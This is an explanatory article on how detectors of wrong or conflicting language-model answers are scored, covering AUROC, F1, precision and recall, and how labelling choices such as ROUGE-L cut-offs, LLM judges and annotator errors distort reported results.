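# Scoring detectors of wrong or conflicting language-model answers: what AUROC and F1 measure and what they miss

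## What a conflict detector does and how its decisions are counted

A conflict detector is a program that checks the output of a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. LLMs produce fluent text whether or not it is true, so readers often cannot recognize a wrong answer by its style. The detector examines the answer, the documents in the model's prompt or the model's internal activity, and gives each case a number called the detector score. The higher the score, the more likely it is that the answer is wrong or that two sources of knowledge contradict each other. Developers can then withhold high-scoring answers or pass them to a person.

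To test a detector, evaluators collect a set of cases and give each one a conflict label, a yes-or-no mark that they treat as the truth. They then compare the detector's scores with the labels. AUROC and F1, the two most common summary figures for detectors, are both calculated from that comparison.

### Three kinds of conflict

A language model can take a fact from its parameters or from its context. The parameters are the numbers that training adjusted, and researchers call the facts encoded there parametric knowledge, or memory. The context is the user's prompt, the earlier conversation and any documents that a search tool has added. The survey *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2024) sorts conflicts by which of these sources disagree. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) applies the same scheme to AI agents whose stored memories contradict their written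 procedures.

In a context-memory conflict, the supplied text contradicts what the model learned in training. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) gives the example of an obscure film, *Supercock*. The model learned in training that Gus Trikonis directed it, but a sentence inserted before the question names David Nutter. Across 450 questions of this type, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the planted answer 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. Following the inserted sentence produces a wrong answer here, but it would produce a right one if the sentence corrected an outdated fact.

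An inter-context conflict is a disagreement between documents. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) gives the example question "What is the population of Cleveland, Wisconsin?" A search may return passages with different figures from different dates, and each figure may be correct for its year. Another question in the paper asks when the University of Warsaw was established. One passage gives the real date, 1816, and others give years that researchers made up for the test. A model that answers 1816 is correct, but the documents still conflict.

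The third kind, intra-memory conflict, is within the model itself. Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, studied 8,746 changes of office-holder, such as one chief executive succeeding another. They count a conflict when the plain question ("Who is the CEO of this company?") makes the old name more probable than the new one, but adding a date ("As of 2024 ...") reverses the order. This shows that the model has stored both names. They set aside records where the model could not produce the new name even with the date, since a model that never learned of the succession gives the same outdated answer without having a conflict.

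Xu and colleagues define this third kind more loosely, as different answers to questions that mean the same thing, and list the randomness of text generation among its causes. Two teams could therefore test the same model on the same question and disagree about whether the model has a conflict.

Conflict and error are separate properties. A conflict is a relation between two sources, while an error is a mismatch between an answer and the facts. *Conflicts in Texts* (2025) also distinguishes knowledge conflicts from hallucinations, the usual name for false or unsupported output. All four combinations occur: the Nutter answer involves a conflict and is wrong, 1816 involves a conflict and is right, the unlearned succession is wrong without a conflict, and most ordinary correct answers involve no conflict. In *Analyzing the Correlation Between Hallucinations and Knowledge Conflicts in Large Language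 Models*, Laraspata, Castellano and Vessio (2026) looked for the same separation in models' internal activity. They trained classifiers to recognise one property, tested them on the other, and concluded that conflict patterns do not fully account for hallucinations.

Even within one experiment, "conflict" can refer to the input or to the model's reasoning. In *Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built inputs with pairwise conflicts between an image, a text and the model's trained knowledge, then checked whether the conflict appeared in the model's written reasoning. It did in 78% to 90% of cases, depending on the model. Labels based on the input would therefore differ from labels based on the reasoning in at least a tenth of cases.

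### How detectors arrive at a score

Some detectors compare texts. An entailment model is a classifier that takes two passages and decides whether the first supports the second, contradicts it or does neither. An LLM judge does a similar job when a developer prompts a language model to say whether an answer is correct or whether two statements conflict. Liu and colleagues break a response into single claims, then have an LLM mark each claim against each document as supported, contradicted or irrelevant. A claim counts as a conflict if at least one document supports it and at least one other contradicts it. (An entailment model could replace the LLM in the marking step.) Their method outputs a yes or no, with no graded score to which different thresholds could be applied. Judges are also costly to run and make factual mistakes, as Cherif (2026) notes in *HalluScan*.

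A second family asks the model the same question several times and measures how far the answers disagree. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, give a medical example. Asked for the target of the drug sotorasib, a model sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D. Their method groups the answers by meaning, putting two in one group when each entails the other, and computes the entropy of the groups:

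SE = −Σ p(group) × log p(group)

where p(group) is the share of answers in that group. If seven of ten answers name G12C and three name G12D, the entropy is −(0.7 × ln 0.7 + 0.3 × ln 0.3), or about 0.61. An even split gives 0.69, the most that two groups can give. Ten answers with one meaning give 0, and they give 0 even if all ten are wrong. The grouping can also fail in the other direction. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model answered sometimes "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The method put these in different groups and scored a correct answer as doubtful.

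Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy as a detector of wrong answers. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2025) describes work that uses it to measure intra-memory conflict. Because the two uses have different labels, a good result at detecting wrong answers is no evidence that semantic entropy measures conflict well.

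Token-probability measures need only one answer. A model writes in tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for each candidate token before choosing one. Suppose the three tokens of an answer had probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. Their product is 0.36, and the average of their negative logarithms is about 0.34. A larger average means a less confident answer and so a higher detector score. This takes little computation, but *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) notes that a model may spread its probability over several wordings of one idea, which makes each wording look uncertain. The measure also misses errors that the model writes with high probability. Interfaces can also limit access to the probabilities. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, asked for the five most likely candidates at each position,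 but the interface to GPT-5.4 returned only one.

The last family is probes, small classifiers trained on a language model's internal activity. Zhao, Devoto and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering*, gave models the same questions with two sorts of context, one agreeing with the answer learned in training and one contradicting it. They recorded the activity at the last position before the answer began and trained a logistic regression to tell the two sorts apart. It did best on activity from the middle layers. Once trained, a probe takes almost no compute to run, but training it requires labelled examples, and using it requires access to the model's internals, which commercial services rarely allow.

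Pawar and colleagues compared thirteen detectors on seven sets of questions and found that none was best on all seven, so a team usually has to run its own evaluation. The first thing to check is whether a detector gives higher scores to wrong answers or to correct ones. Cherif tested six detectors on answers from small models, and three of them scored correct answers higher than wrong ones.

### Counting decisions on seven answers

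The detector turns scores into decisions by flagging every case that scores at or above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and three of seven answers are labeled "conflict".

| Answer | Detector score | Conflict label | Flagged at 0.5 | Counts as |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.9 | yes | yes | true positive |
| B | 0.7 | no | yes | false positive |
| C | 0.6 | yes | yes | true positive |
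| D | 0.4 | yes | no | false negative |
| E | 0.3 | no | no | true negative |
| F | 0.2 | no | no | true negative |
| G | 0.1 | no | no | true negative |

"Positive" means only that the detector raised a flag, and "true" means that its decision to flag or not matches the label. The totals are 2 true positives (TP), 1 false positive (FP), 1 false negative (FN) and 3 true negatives (TN). The false positive is B, a false alarm, and the false negative is D, a missed conflict.

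The usual rates are fractions of these four counts, and they differ mainly in what they divide by:

- Precision = TP / (TP + FP) = 2/3, or about 67%. Of the answers that the detector flagged, this share were conflicts.
- Recall = TP / (TP + FN) = 2/3, also about 67%. Of the conflicts, the detector flagged this share. Many papers write "true positive rate" for the same thing.
- False positive rate = FP / (FP + TN) = 1/4, or 25%. Of the non-conflicts, the detector flagged this share.
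- Base rate = (TP + FN) / all cases = 3/7, or about 43%. This one describes the data and stays the same whatever the detector does.

Precision and recall are equal here only because there is one false positive and one false negative. In general they measure different things. Low precision wastes the time of a reviewer who has to read every flagged answer, while low recall means that some conflicts are never reviewed.

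People often confuse precision with the false positive rate because both involve false alarms. Hossain and colleagues trained a probe on the model Mistral-7B to find outdated office-holders, and at a threshold of 0.15 it produced 16 true positives, 130 false positives, 55 false negatives and 1,136 true negatives. The false positive rate is the share of non-conflicts that were flagged, 130 out of 1,266, or about 10%. Precision is the share of flags that were correct, 16 out of 146, or about 11%, so roughly eight of every nine flags were false alarms. Precision was low despite the low false positive rate because conflicts were rare (71 cases in 1,337, a base rate of 5.3%), and a tenth of the non-conflicts far outnumbered the conflicts that the probe caught. Its recall was 23%.

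The same counts show why accuracy, the share of all decisions that agree with the labels, is a poor guide. The probe was right in 1,152 of 1,337 cases, or 86%, but a program that never flagged anything would have been right in 95%.

By contrast, Liu and colleagues tested an LLM-based method on 1,280 conflicts and 1,013 non-conflicts. Its published rates correspond to about 1,153 true positives, 23 false positives, 127 false negatives and 990 true negatives, giving a precision of 98% and a recall of 90%. The task was easier in at least one respect, since the documents the LLM read contained both sides of each conflict. The base rate, 56%, was also about ten times that of the Mistral test.

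Some papers report the complements of these rates. Tang and colleagues report a true negative rate of 88.7% and a false negative rate of 46.6% for their probe, which reads a model's activity token by token. Subtracting each from 100% gives a false positive rate of 11.3% and a recall of 53.4%.

### Training, validation and test data

Nothing in the seven answers makes 0.5 the right threshold. Lowering it to 0.4 would turn D into a true positive and raise recall to 100% with no extra false alarms. But a threshold chosen by looking at these seven answers might not suit the next seven. Evaluators therefore split their labelled cases into three sets. They use the training set to fit the detector itself, for example the weights of a probe, and the validation set to make the remaining choices, above all the threshold. They leave the test set untouched until those choices are final, and the published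 counts should come from it alone.

Hossain and colleagues used 5,240 of their records for training, 1,306 for validation, 1,337 for testing and 863 for calibration, which converts raw scores into probabilities. Because conflicts are rare, the test set contained only 71 for Mistral-7B and 32 for the smallest of the four models. A single conflict therefore accounted for about three percentage points of the smallest model's recall.

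The parts must also be independent in content. In an earlier version of the same experiment, records about one organisation or country could appear in both the training and test data, and the team calibrated on the same cases it reported results on. After the team fixed both leaks, AUROC fell for all four models. For the smallest model it fell from 0.60 to 0.47, which is no better than the 0.5 expected from scores that carry no information.

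Even detectors that aren't trained on labels need validation data. Semantic entropy has no weights to fit, but Pawar and colleagues still had to choose how similar two answers must be to share a group. They chose this threshold using separate examples, which they excluded from the evaluation. Their question sets had only 30 to 200 cases, so they used five-fold cross-validation. They divided the cases into five parts, fitted any trainable detector on four, scored the fifth, and rotated until every case had a score from a detector that had not seen it in training.

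A clean split protects only against overfitting to the collected cases, which may still differ from those the detector is later used on. The detector in *ConflictRAG* (2026) checks pairs of documents for contradictions. Its F1, which combines precision and recall in one figure, was 88.7% on a collection with artificially inserted contradictions and 83.4% on pairs from AmbigQA, a collection of naturally ambiguous questions.

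## Deciding which answers are labelled wrong or conflicting

Every method of labelling answers as wrong or conflicting makes mistakes. In *The Illusion of Progress*, Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025) changed the labelling method while keeping a model's answers and a detector's scores fixed. The detector's AUROC (the chance that a randomly drawn wrong answer scores higher than a randomly drawn right one) fell from 0.852 to 0.584.

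### Planted conflicts and natural disagreements

The easiest way to get labelled conflicts is to create them. Entity substitution does this by taking a question whose answer is a named entity, such as a person or place, and replacing that entity in the supporting passage with another of the same type. Liu, Ning and colleagues (2024), in *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts*, applied this method to Google results for 3,610 questions and varied the proportion of altered passages. Evaluators know which passages they altered, so nobody has to read the passages to label them, and the evaluators can choose the base rate.

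However, errors written on purpose are often easier to detect than real ones. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small language model as a detector. Its F1 was 0.996 on HaluEval, a collection in which GPT-3.5 was told to write the wrong answers, but 0.671 and 0.663 on two collections of errors that models had made unprompted. F1 also depends on the share of wrong answers, which differs between the collections, but accuracy shows the same pattern. It was 99.6% on HaluEval, where flagging nothing would score about 50%. On the other two collections it was 87.4% and 72.7%, where flagging nothing would score about 71% and 65%.

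A planted error may differ from its surroundings in style, and a detector can learn the style instead of the error. To check for this, *PARALLAX* (2026) compares every detector with an AUROC above 0.85 against a baseline that uses only the surface text. If their AUROCs differ by less than 0.05, the detector may have found an artefact of how the collection was built.

Labels can also be wrong when the errors are planted deliberately. A model told to write a wrong answer sometimes writes a right one, and the "clean" cases may contain errors that nobody planted.

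To label natural disagreements, people have to read the documents. Liu, Ning and colleagues took 1,510 questions that earlier annotators had marked as unambiguous, fetched up to ten Google results for each, and paid crowd workers to work out which answer each result would give if read alone. They counted a question as a conflict if the answers differed, which happened for about a quarter of the questions. This definition is looser than contradiction, since two passages can suggest different answers without either ruling out the other.

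Only 12 of 41 candidates passed the qualifying exam for this work, but a single worker labelled each question, in under three minutes on average. One of the researchers then relabelled 50 questions and compared the results using Cohen's kappa, the usual measure of agreement between labellers:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Here it was 0.615. If each side labelled a quarter of the questions as conflicts, chance agreement would be 0.75² + 0.25², or 62.5%. A kappa of 0.615 would then mean that the two sides agreed on about 86% of the questions and disagreed on roughly one in seven.

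Answers are harder still to label when the source documents are long. Chen and colleagues trained 18 annotators to check answers against source texts that ran to 94,000 characters. A single annotator was right about 77% of the time, and when two agreed, they were right 89% of the time. The team therefore took the majority of several votes on each sentence, collecting up to six where annotators disagreed. Each answer then received the most severe label given to any of its sentences. This rule is common, but it makes a long answer more likely to be labelled wrong simply because it has more sentences.

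### Labels taken from the model's own behaviour

When one side of a conflict is the model's memory, the evaluator has to question the model, because annotators cannot look up what it has stored and so planting conflicts or reading for them is not enough. Hossain and colleagues did this by asking about office-holders with and without a date.

Labels of this kind apply only to the model they were made for. The false sentence about the film *Supercock*, for example, contradicts what a model learned if that included the real director's name, but not if the model never learned of the film. The evaluator has to repeat the labelling for every new model, and rewording the question may change some of the labels.

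The evaluation is also partly circular if the labels and the detector's scores come from the same token probabilities. An experiment by Chen and colleagues shows how large such an effect can be when the labels and the detector share a prompt instead. They had an LLM label their test answers, and its labels matched the human ones 74.9% of the time. They then tested a detector that used the same prompt with three examples added. Its F1 was 0.929 against the LLM's labels and 0.692 against the human labels.

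### Matching words against a reference answer

When the aim is to find wrong answers, there is a shortcut. Many question collections include a short reference answer, and a program can count how many words the model's answer shares with it. The usual measure is ROUGE-L, which Chin-Yew Lin published in 2004 for scoring summaries. It finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. P is the length of that sequence divided by the number of words in the answer, and R is its length divided by the number of words in the reference:

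ROUGE-L = 2PR / (P + R)

Evaluators pick a cut-off score and label every answer below it as wrong. Janiak and colleagues used 0.3, and two of their examples show that this can label correct answers as wrong and wrong answers as correct.

- Asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, a model replied "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813." The reference is "1813". One word of twelve matches, so P = 1/12, R = 1 and ROUGE-L is 0.15. A correct answer gets the label "wrong".
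- Asked how many episodes season 14 of *Grey's Anatomy* had, a model replied "23 episodes". The reference is "24 episodes". Half the words match on each side, so ROUGE-L is 0.5, and a wrong answer gets the label "correct".

With a one-word reference, a correct answer of n words scores 2/(n + 1). It is therefore labelled wrong if it has six or more words at a cut-off of 0.3, or four or more at 0.5. Papers on detectors have used both cut-offs (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026, *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*), so two papers may label the same answer differently.

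### How AUROC changed under a different labelling method

Janiak and colleagues measured how the choice of labelling method affects published results. They used 3,610 questions from NQ-Open (real Google searches), 3,842 from TriviaQA (trivia) and 4,150 from SQuAD (reading-comprehension questions, here without their passages). Two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, each gave one main answer per question, plus ten further samples for the detectors that need them. The team labelled every main answer twice, once with ROUGE-L at a threshold of 0.3 and once with GPT-4o-mini as a judge, and computed each detector's AUROC under both sets of labels.

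The table gives results for Mistral on NQ-Open, with no example answers in the prompt. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability described in the previous section, so it ranks answers in the same order. Eigenscore and eRank are computed from the model's internal activity. Answer length is a deliberately crude baseline that treats longer answers as more suspect.

| Detector | AUROC, ROUGE labels | AUROC, judge labels | Fall as a share of the ROUGE figure |
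| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer length | 0.934 | 0.634 | 32% |
| eRank | 0.925 | 0.678 | 27% |
| Eigenscore | 0.873 | 0.669 | 23% |
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 | 31% |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 | 13% |

The order changes along with the numbers. Semantic entropy is last under ROUGE labels and first under the judge's.

The paper reports that perplexity's AUROC fell by 45.9%, which is the difference, 0.268, divided by the lower value, 0.584. Dividing by the starting value, 0.852, gives about 31%. Measuring from 0.5, the AUROC of uninformative scores, is more useful. Perplexity's margin over chance shrank from 0.352 to 0.084, a loss of about three quarters.

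This was the largest fall among the established detectors. For Llama on the same questions, perplexity's score barely changed (0.709 to 0.700), and on TriviaQA it rose from 0.733 to 0.789. ROUGE worked particularly badly on Mistral's answers. Mistral answered 39.0% of the NQ-Open questions correctly by the judge's labels but only 7.8% by ROUGE's, so ROUGE must have marked as wrong at least four fifths of the answers the judge accepted. Adding five example answers to the prompt to show the model the format narrowed the gap for Mistral's perplexity to 0.804 against 0.632.

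To find out whether the judge or ROUGE labelled answers more accurately, three people assessed 200 of Mistral's NQ-Open answers, agreeing with a kappa of 0.799. Compared with their consensus, the judge had a precision of 0.736 and a recall of 0.957. ROUGE had the same recall but a precision of 0.401. These rates fit a sample of 70 wrong answers and 130 right ones, in which both methods caught 67 of the wrong answers, but the judge also labelled 24 right answers as wrong and ROUGE mislabelled 100.

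The preprint of *The Illusion of Progress* reverses this result, describing ROUGE as having high precision and missing many hallucinations. The published version corrects the main passage to high recall and low precision, but leaves in one sentence about "high precision". The table is the same in both versions and is more reliable than the text. The counts above reproduce its precision and recall. They also reproduce its agreement figures, 0.723 for the judge and 0.142 for ROUGE, when agreement is calculated as Cohen's kappa.

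However, the team chose the 200 answers for disagreement between ROUGE and the judge, rather than at random. The two methods must still have agreed on some of them, since both caught 67 of the 70 wrong answers. The study is good evidence that the judge is usually right when the two differ, but 0.401 is not an estimate of ROUGE's precision on ordinary answers.

### LLM judges and the criterion in their prompt

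Recent papers have largely switched to using language models as judges. *DRIFT* (2026), for example, rejects string matching as unreliable and uses labels from GPT-4o. Some teams first check the judge against human labels. For *HALP* (2026), a study of models that read images, three experts labelled 200 examples, and GPT-4 matched their consensus on 97%.

A judge that does well on one collection may do worse on another. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared several automatic metrics with human labels on five sets of dialogues and questions. GPT-4 agreed with people most consistently, averaging 0.74 on weighted F1 (the average of each label's F1, weighted by how common the label is), where guessing would score 0.50 to 0.56. But its results ranged from 0.66 to 0.84, and a classifier trained on dialogue beat it on two of the five sets. The classifier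 scored 0.49 and 0.53 on the two sets from HaluEval, no better than guessing.

Kulkarni and colleagues also found two metrics that labelled every answer in two of the sets as a hallucination. Because most answers there were hallucinations, the two metrics were right most of the time, and their labels overlapped heavily with those of better metrics. Raw agreement, like accuracy, can therefore be high for a metric that gives every answer the same label. Such a metric would get a kappa of 0.

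A more basic difficulty is deciding what the judge should count as wrong. Valjakka and colleagues separate two criteria. Under reference faithfulness, an answer is wrong if any claim in it lacks support in the reference. Under factual correctness, it is wrong only if a claim contradicts the reference or is a specific falsehood. With the reference "1813" for *Pride and Prejudice*, the criteria give these labels:

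| Answer | Reference faithfulness | Factual correctness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1813 | correct | correct |
| 1815 | wrong | wrong |
| 1813, by Emily Brontë | wrong | wrong |
| 1813, by Jane Austen | wrong | correct |

Only the last row differs, but answers like it are common because chatbots tend to elaborate. The team had one person label 900 answers for factual correctness and a second person label 300 of them, with a kappa of 0.808 between the two. They then ran seven judges with prompts for each criterion. With the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5.4 labelled 144 of Mistral's 147 correct answers as wrong, and its kappa with the human labels was 0.02. With the correctness prompt, it labelled only 40 of them as wrong, and kappa rose to 0.62, though it now missed 17 wrong answers. On the other two models' answers, kappa rose from 0.31 to 0.78 and from 0.24 to 0.77.

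The wording of the criterion made the difference. Agreement did not improve when the team rewrote the faithfulness prompt to be structured and detailed like the correctness prompt, and a terse correctness prompt did as well as a detailed one. The judge's ability did not fully explain the effect either. Claude Opus 4.7, also a leading model, had kappas between 0.69 and 0.76 under both prompts, apparently because it applied the faithfulness prompt more leniently. Llama-3-8B, a small judge, did worse with the correctness prompt on two of the three sets of answers, and with that prompt it labelled 117 of Mistral's wrong answers correct.

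Faithfulness may be the right criterion for detectors that check an answer against supplied documents, but evaluators should choose it deliberately. Human labels need the same care. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) report kappas of 0.80 to 0.85 between a judge and four human raters, about as high as those between the raters themselves. But they had told the raters to compare each answer with the reference and ignore their own knowledge. A high kappa under those instructions shows that the judge can recognise an equivalent answer, but gives no assurance about false details that the reference doesn't mention.

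Labelling also needs a rule for refusals. Janiak and colleagues counted "I don't know" as a hallucination. With example answers in the prompt, Llama refused 924 of the 4,150 SQuAD questions, and these refusals made up more than a quarter of its "wrong" labels there. A program that recognised only refusals would therefore have looked like a useful detector. The judge in *CHORD* (2026) first sorts answers into correct, hallucination and abstention, then reduces the three to a yes-or-no label, so a team can see how many abstentions there are before deciding how to treat them.

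### Label errors unrelated to the detector score

Even a careful procedure leaves some labels wrong. If the errors have nothing to do with the detector's scores, their effect on AUROC is predictable. Let a be the share of labelled conflicts that are really non-conflicts, let b be the share of labelled non-conflicts that are really conflicts, and let A be the true AUROC. Draw one labelled conflict and one labelled non-conflict at random. There are four possibilities:

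| What the pair really is | How often | Chance that the labelled conflict scores higher |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both labels right | (1 − a)(1 − b) | A |
| Two non-conflicts | a(1 − b) | 0.5 |
| Two conflicts | (1 − a)b | 0.5 |
| Both labels wrong | ab | 1 − A |

Multiplying the last two columns, adding the rows and simplifying gives:

observed AUROC = 0.5 + (1 − a − b)(A − 0.5)

With a = b = 0.1, the multiplier is 0.8. A detector with a true AUROC of 0.95 then has a measured AUROC of 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.45 = 0.86, and even a perfect detector can't exceed 0.90. A detector at 0.60 drops only to 0.58. All scores move towards 0.5, but as long as a + b is below 1, the better detector still scores higher, apart from chance variation in small samples.

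Santilli and colleagues derive an equivalent expression in an appendix, but the result predates research on their subject. *Learning Only from Relevant Keywords and Unlabeled Documents* (2019) states it in terms of 1 − AUROC, and *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) traces the underlying theory to work from 2015.

The values of a and b depend on how common conflicts are, so they can differ greatly from the labeller's error rates. Suppose 50 of 1,000 cases are conflicts and an annotator mislabels 10% of each kind. The annotator marks 45 real conflicts and 95 non-conflicts as conflicts, so a is 95/140, or 68%. Of the 860 cases marked as non-conflicts, 5 are real conflicts, so b is 0.6%. The multiplier falls to about 0.32, and a detector with a true AUROC of 0.95 appears to score 0.64, even though 90% of the labels are correct.

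An evaluator can also use the formula in reverse. Rechecking a random sample of the labelled conflicts and another of the labelled non-conflicts gives estimates of a and b, and then:

true AUROC = 0.5 + (observed AUROC − 0.5) / (1 − a − b)

This correction is reliable only if label errors are unrelated to detector scores. ROUGE's labels agreed with people far less than the judge's labels did, so by the formula they should have pushed AUROC closer to 0.5. Mistral's detectors instead scored higher under ROUGE, which means that ROUGE's errors must be related to the detector scores and the correction is unreliable for them.

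### When the label and the score both depend on length

Santilli and colleagues identify answer length as one such link. ROUGE-L falls as an answer gets longer, because the extra words lower P. Many detector scores also change with length, such as sequence probability, which is the product of the probabilities of all the tokens. Each factor is below 1, so a longer answer nearly always has a lower product and looks less certain. When a correct answer is long, ROUGE-L labels it wrong and the detector gives it a high score, so the evaluation counts the two mistakes as a success.

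A small example shows the size of the effect. Take six answers to questions with one-word references, and a "detector" that only counts words.

| Answer | Words (detector score) | True label | ROUGE label at 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2 | correct | correct |
| B | 3 | wrong | wrong |
| C | 4 | correct | correct |
| D | 9 | correct | wrong |
| E | 10 | wrong | wrong |
| F | 12 | correct | wrong |

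With the true labels, there are eight pairs of a wrong answer and a correct one. The wrong answer is longer in four, so AUROC is 0.5 and word count does no better than chance. ROUGE mislabels D and F, which again gives eight pairs, but the answer labelled wrong is longer in seven, so AUROC is 0.875.

Santilli and colleagues found the same pattern in real data when they tested eight detectors on four models and four sets of questions. Answer length alone was competitive with more elaborate methods when the labels came from word overlap, but it came last when they came from a judge. The labels also affected what a detector learned. Scores from a probe trained on ROUGE labels had a rank correlation with length of about 0.7 in absolute value, compared with about zero for a probe trained on judge labels.

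This explains the top of the Mistral table. Eigenscore and eRank correlated with answer length at 0.89 and 0.80, and length alone beat every other detector under ROUGE labels. Janiak and colleagues also repeated sentences within Mistral's answers, which adds words but no facts. Four repetitions raised an AUROC on NQ-Open from 0.852 to 0.964 under ROUGE labels.

Length explains perplexity's fall in AUROC less well. Perplexity's correlation with length for Mistral was −0.42, so if higher perplexity counts as a sign of error, the shared dependence on length should have lowered its AUROC under ROUGE. Something else must have contributed to the fall, and the paper doesn't identify it.

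Length is also a weak but real sign of error. When Janiak and colleagues asked Mistral for detailed answers to the same questions, its accuracy fell from 69.7% to 60.4%, and length alone had an AUROC of 0.634 under the judge's labels. A detector that responds to length may therefore be detecting some real errors. To show how much the detector adds beyond length, an evaluator can report the AUROC of answer length alongside the detector's.

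Santilli and colleagues recommend judges because judges make fewer errors and those errors depend less on answer length, but a judge can share other biases with a detector. If the same LLM labels the answers and supplies the detector score, an error in its knowledge affects both the labels and the scores. Comparing several labelling methods can reveal such problems. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) labels the same answers with a judge and two overlap measures, and reports the results for each separately.

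### Label errors in the hard cases

The formula can also fail when nobody has used a crude method. Careful annotators make most of their mistakes on hard cases, and the detector may find the same cases hard. Suppose a detector gives these scores:

- conflicts: 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.4
- non-conflicts: 0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0.05

Of the 25 possible pairs, only one is in the wrong order (0.4 against 0.5), so the true AUROC is 0.96. If an annotator mislabels one conflict and one non-conflict, a and b are both 0.2. The formula then gives an observed AUROC of 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.46, or 0.776, which is exactly the average over all 25 ways of choosing the two mistakes. The individual results vary widely. If the annotator mislabels the two clearest cases (0.9 and 0.05), AUROC drops to 0.60. If the annotator mislabels the two borderline cases (0.4 and 0.5), it rises to 1.00, because the annotator has made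 the same two errors as the detector.

The derivation fails in the table rows with a value of 0.5. That value is right only if non-conflicts mislabelled as conflicts are scored like other non-conflicts, so that they score higher in half of their comparisons with them. A non-conflict that annotators mislabel because it looks like a conflict will often have a high score, and it will then score higher in more than half. The measured AUROC may therefore already be too high, and correcting it with the formula would increase the error, since the formula raises any AUROC that is already above 0.5.

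Chen and colleagues compared random label errors with errors from human disagreement by adding 15% false labels to their test set. An LLM judge used as a detector had an F1 of 0.694 against the clean labels and 0.609 after random flips. When the false labels came from annotators who had disagreed with the majority, F1 was 0.680 or 0.651, depending on how the team chose the labels. The team suspects that human disagreements cluster in hard cases, where the detector's own errors partly cancel them out, whereas random flips mostly affect easy cases that the detector had got right.

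The overall label error rate is therefore not enough to tell how far an AUROC is off. When evaluators recheck a sample, they should also record the detector score of each mislabelled case. The formula applies if mislabelled non-conflicts score about the same as other non-conflicts, and mislabelled conflicts about the same as other conflicts. If the mislabelled cases cluster at particular scores, the evaluators need to correct the labels and recompute the AUROC.

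## Computing AUROC and reading what it says

Each threshold gives one operating point, a pair of recall and false positive rate. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises all the operating points a detector can produce.

### From a moving threshold to an area

In the seven-answer example, the conflicts scored 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 and the non-conflicts 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The curve starts at a threshold so high that the detector flags nothing, and each later point comes from lowering the threshold past one more score.

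| Threshold | Newly flagged | Recall | False positive rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| above 0.9 | nothing | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | conflict | 1/3 | 0 |
| 0.7 | non-conflict | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| 0.6 | conflict | 2/3 | 1/4 |
| 0.4 | conflict | 1 | 1/4 |
| 0.3 | non-conflict | 1 | 2/4 |
| 0.2 | non-conflict | 1 | 3/4 |
| 0.1 | non-conflict | 1 | 1 |

The ROC curve plots recall on the vertical axis against the false positive rate on the horizontal axis. Each conflict moves the curve up by 1/3, and each non-conflict moves it right by 1/4. The area under the curve therefore consists of four columns, one per non-conflict, each 1/4 wide. The first column has height 1/3 and the other three have height 1, so the area is 1/4 × (1/3 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 10/12, or 0.83.

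Each column's height is the share of conflicts the detector had already flagged when it reached that non-conflict, which is the share that scored higher. Averaging the heights therefore gives the share of all conflict/non-conflict pairs in which the conflict scored higher. Counting pairs directly gives the same result. The detector ranks ten of the 3 × 4 = 12 pairs correctly and two incorrectly, because the non-conflict at 0.7 outscores the conflicts at 0.6 and 0.4.

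Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, explained this equivalence to radiologists, who were using ROC curves to compare imaging systems. The equivalence holds for any distribution of scores.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Squaring all seven would leave it at 0.83, so it can't show whether a score of 0.9 corresponds to a 90% probability. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) makes this point about all rank-based measures. An AUROC of 0.83 also doesn't mean that 83% of the detector's decisions are right, because decisions require a threshold and AUROC isn't tied to one.

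### Ties and yes-or-no detectors

A tied pair counts as half. If the non-conflict at 0.7 had scored 0.6, it would have tied with a conflict. The threshold would have reached both at once, and the curve would have moved diagonally through one cell of the grid. Half of that cell would lie under the curve, so the total would be 10.5 out of 12, or 0.875.

Coarse scores produce many ties. In Hanley and McNeil's example, a reader rated 109 brain scans on a five-point scale from "definitely normal" to "definitely abnormal". Of the 2,958 pairs of one diseased and one healthy patient, 310 were tied, and the area was 0.893. A smooth curve fitted to the same ratings gave 0.911, because a coarse scale understates the reader's ability to tell the cases apart.

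A detector that answers only yes or no is the extreme case. It has a single operating point, joined by straight lines to the two corners of the plot, and its AUROC simplifies to:

AUROC = (recall + 1 − false positive rate) / 2

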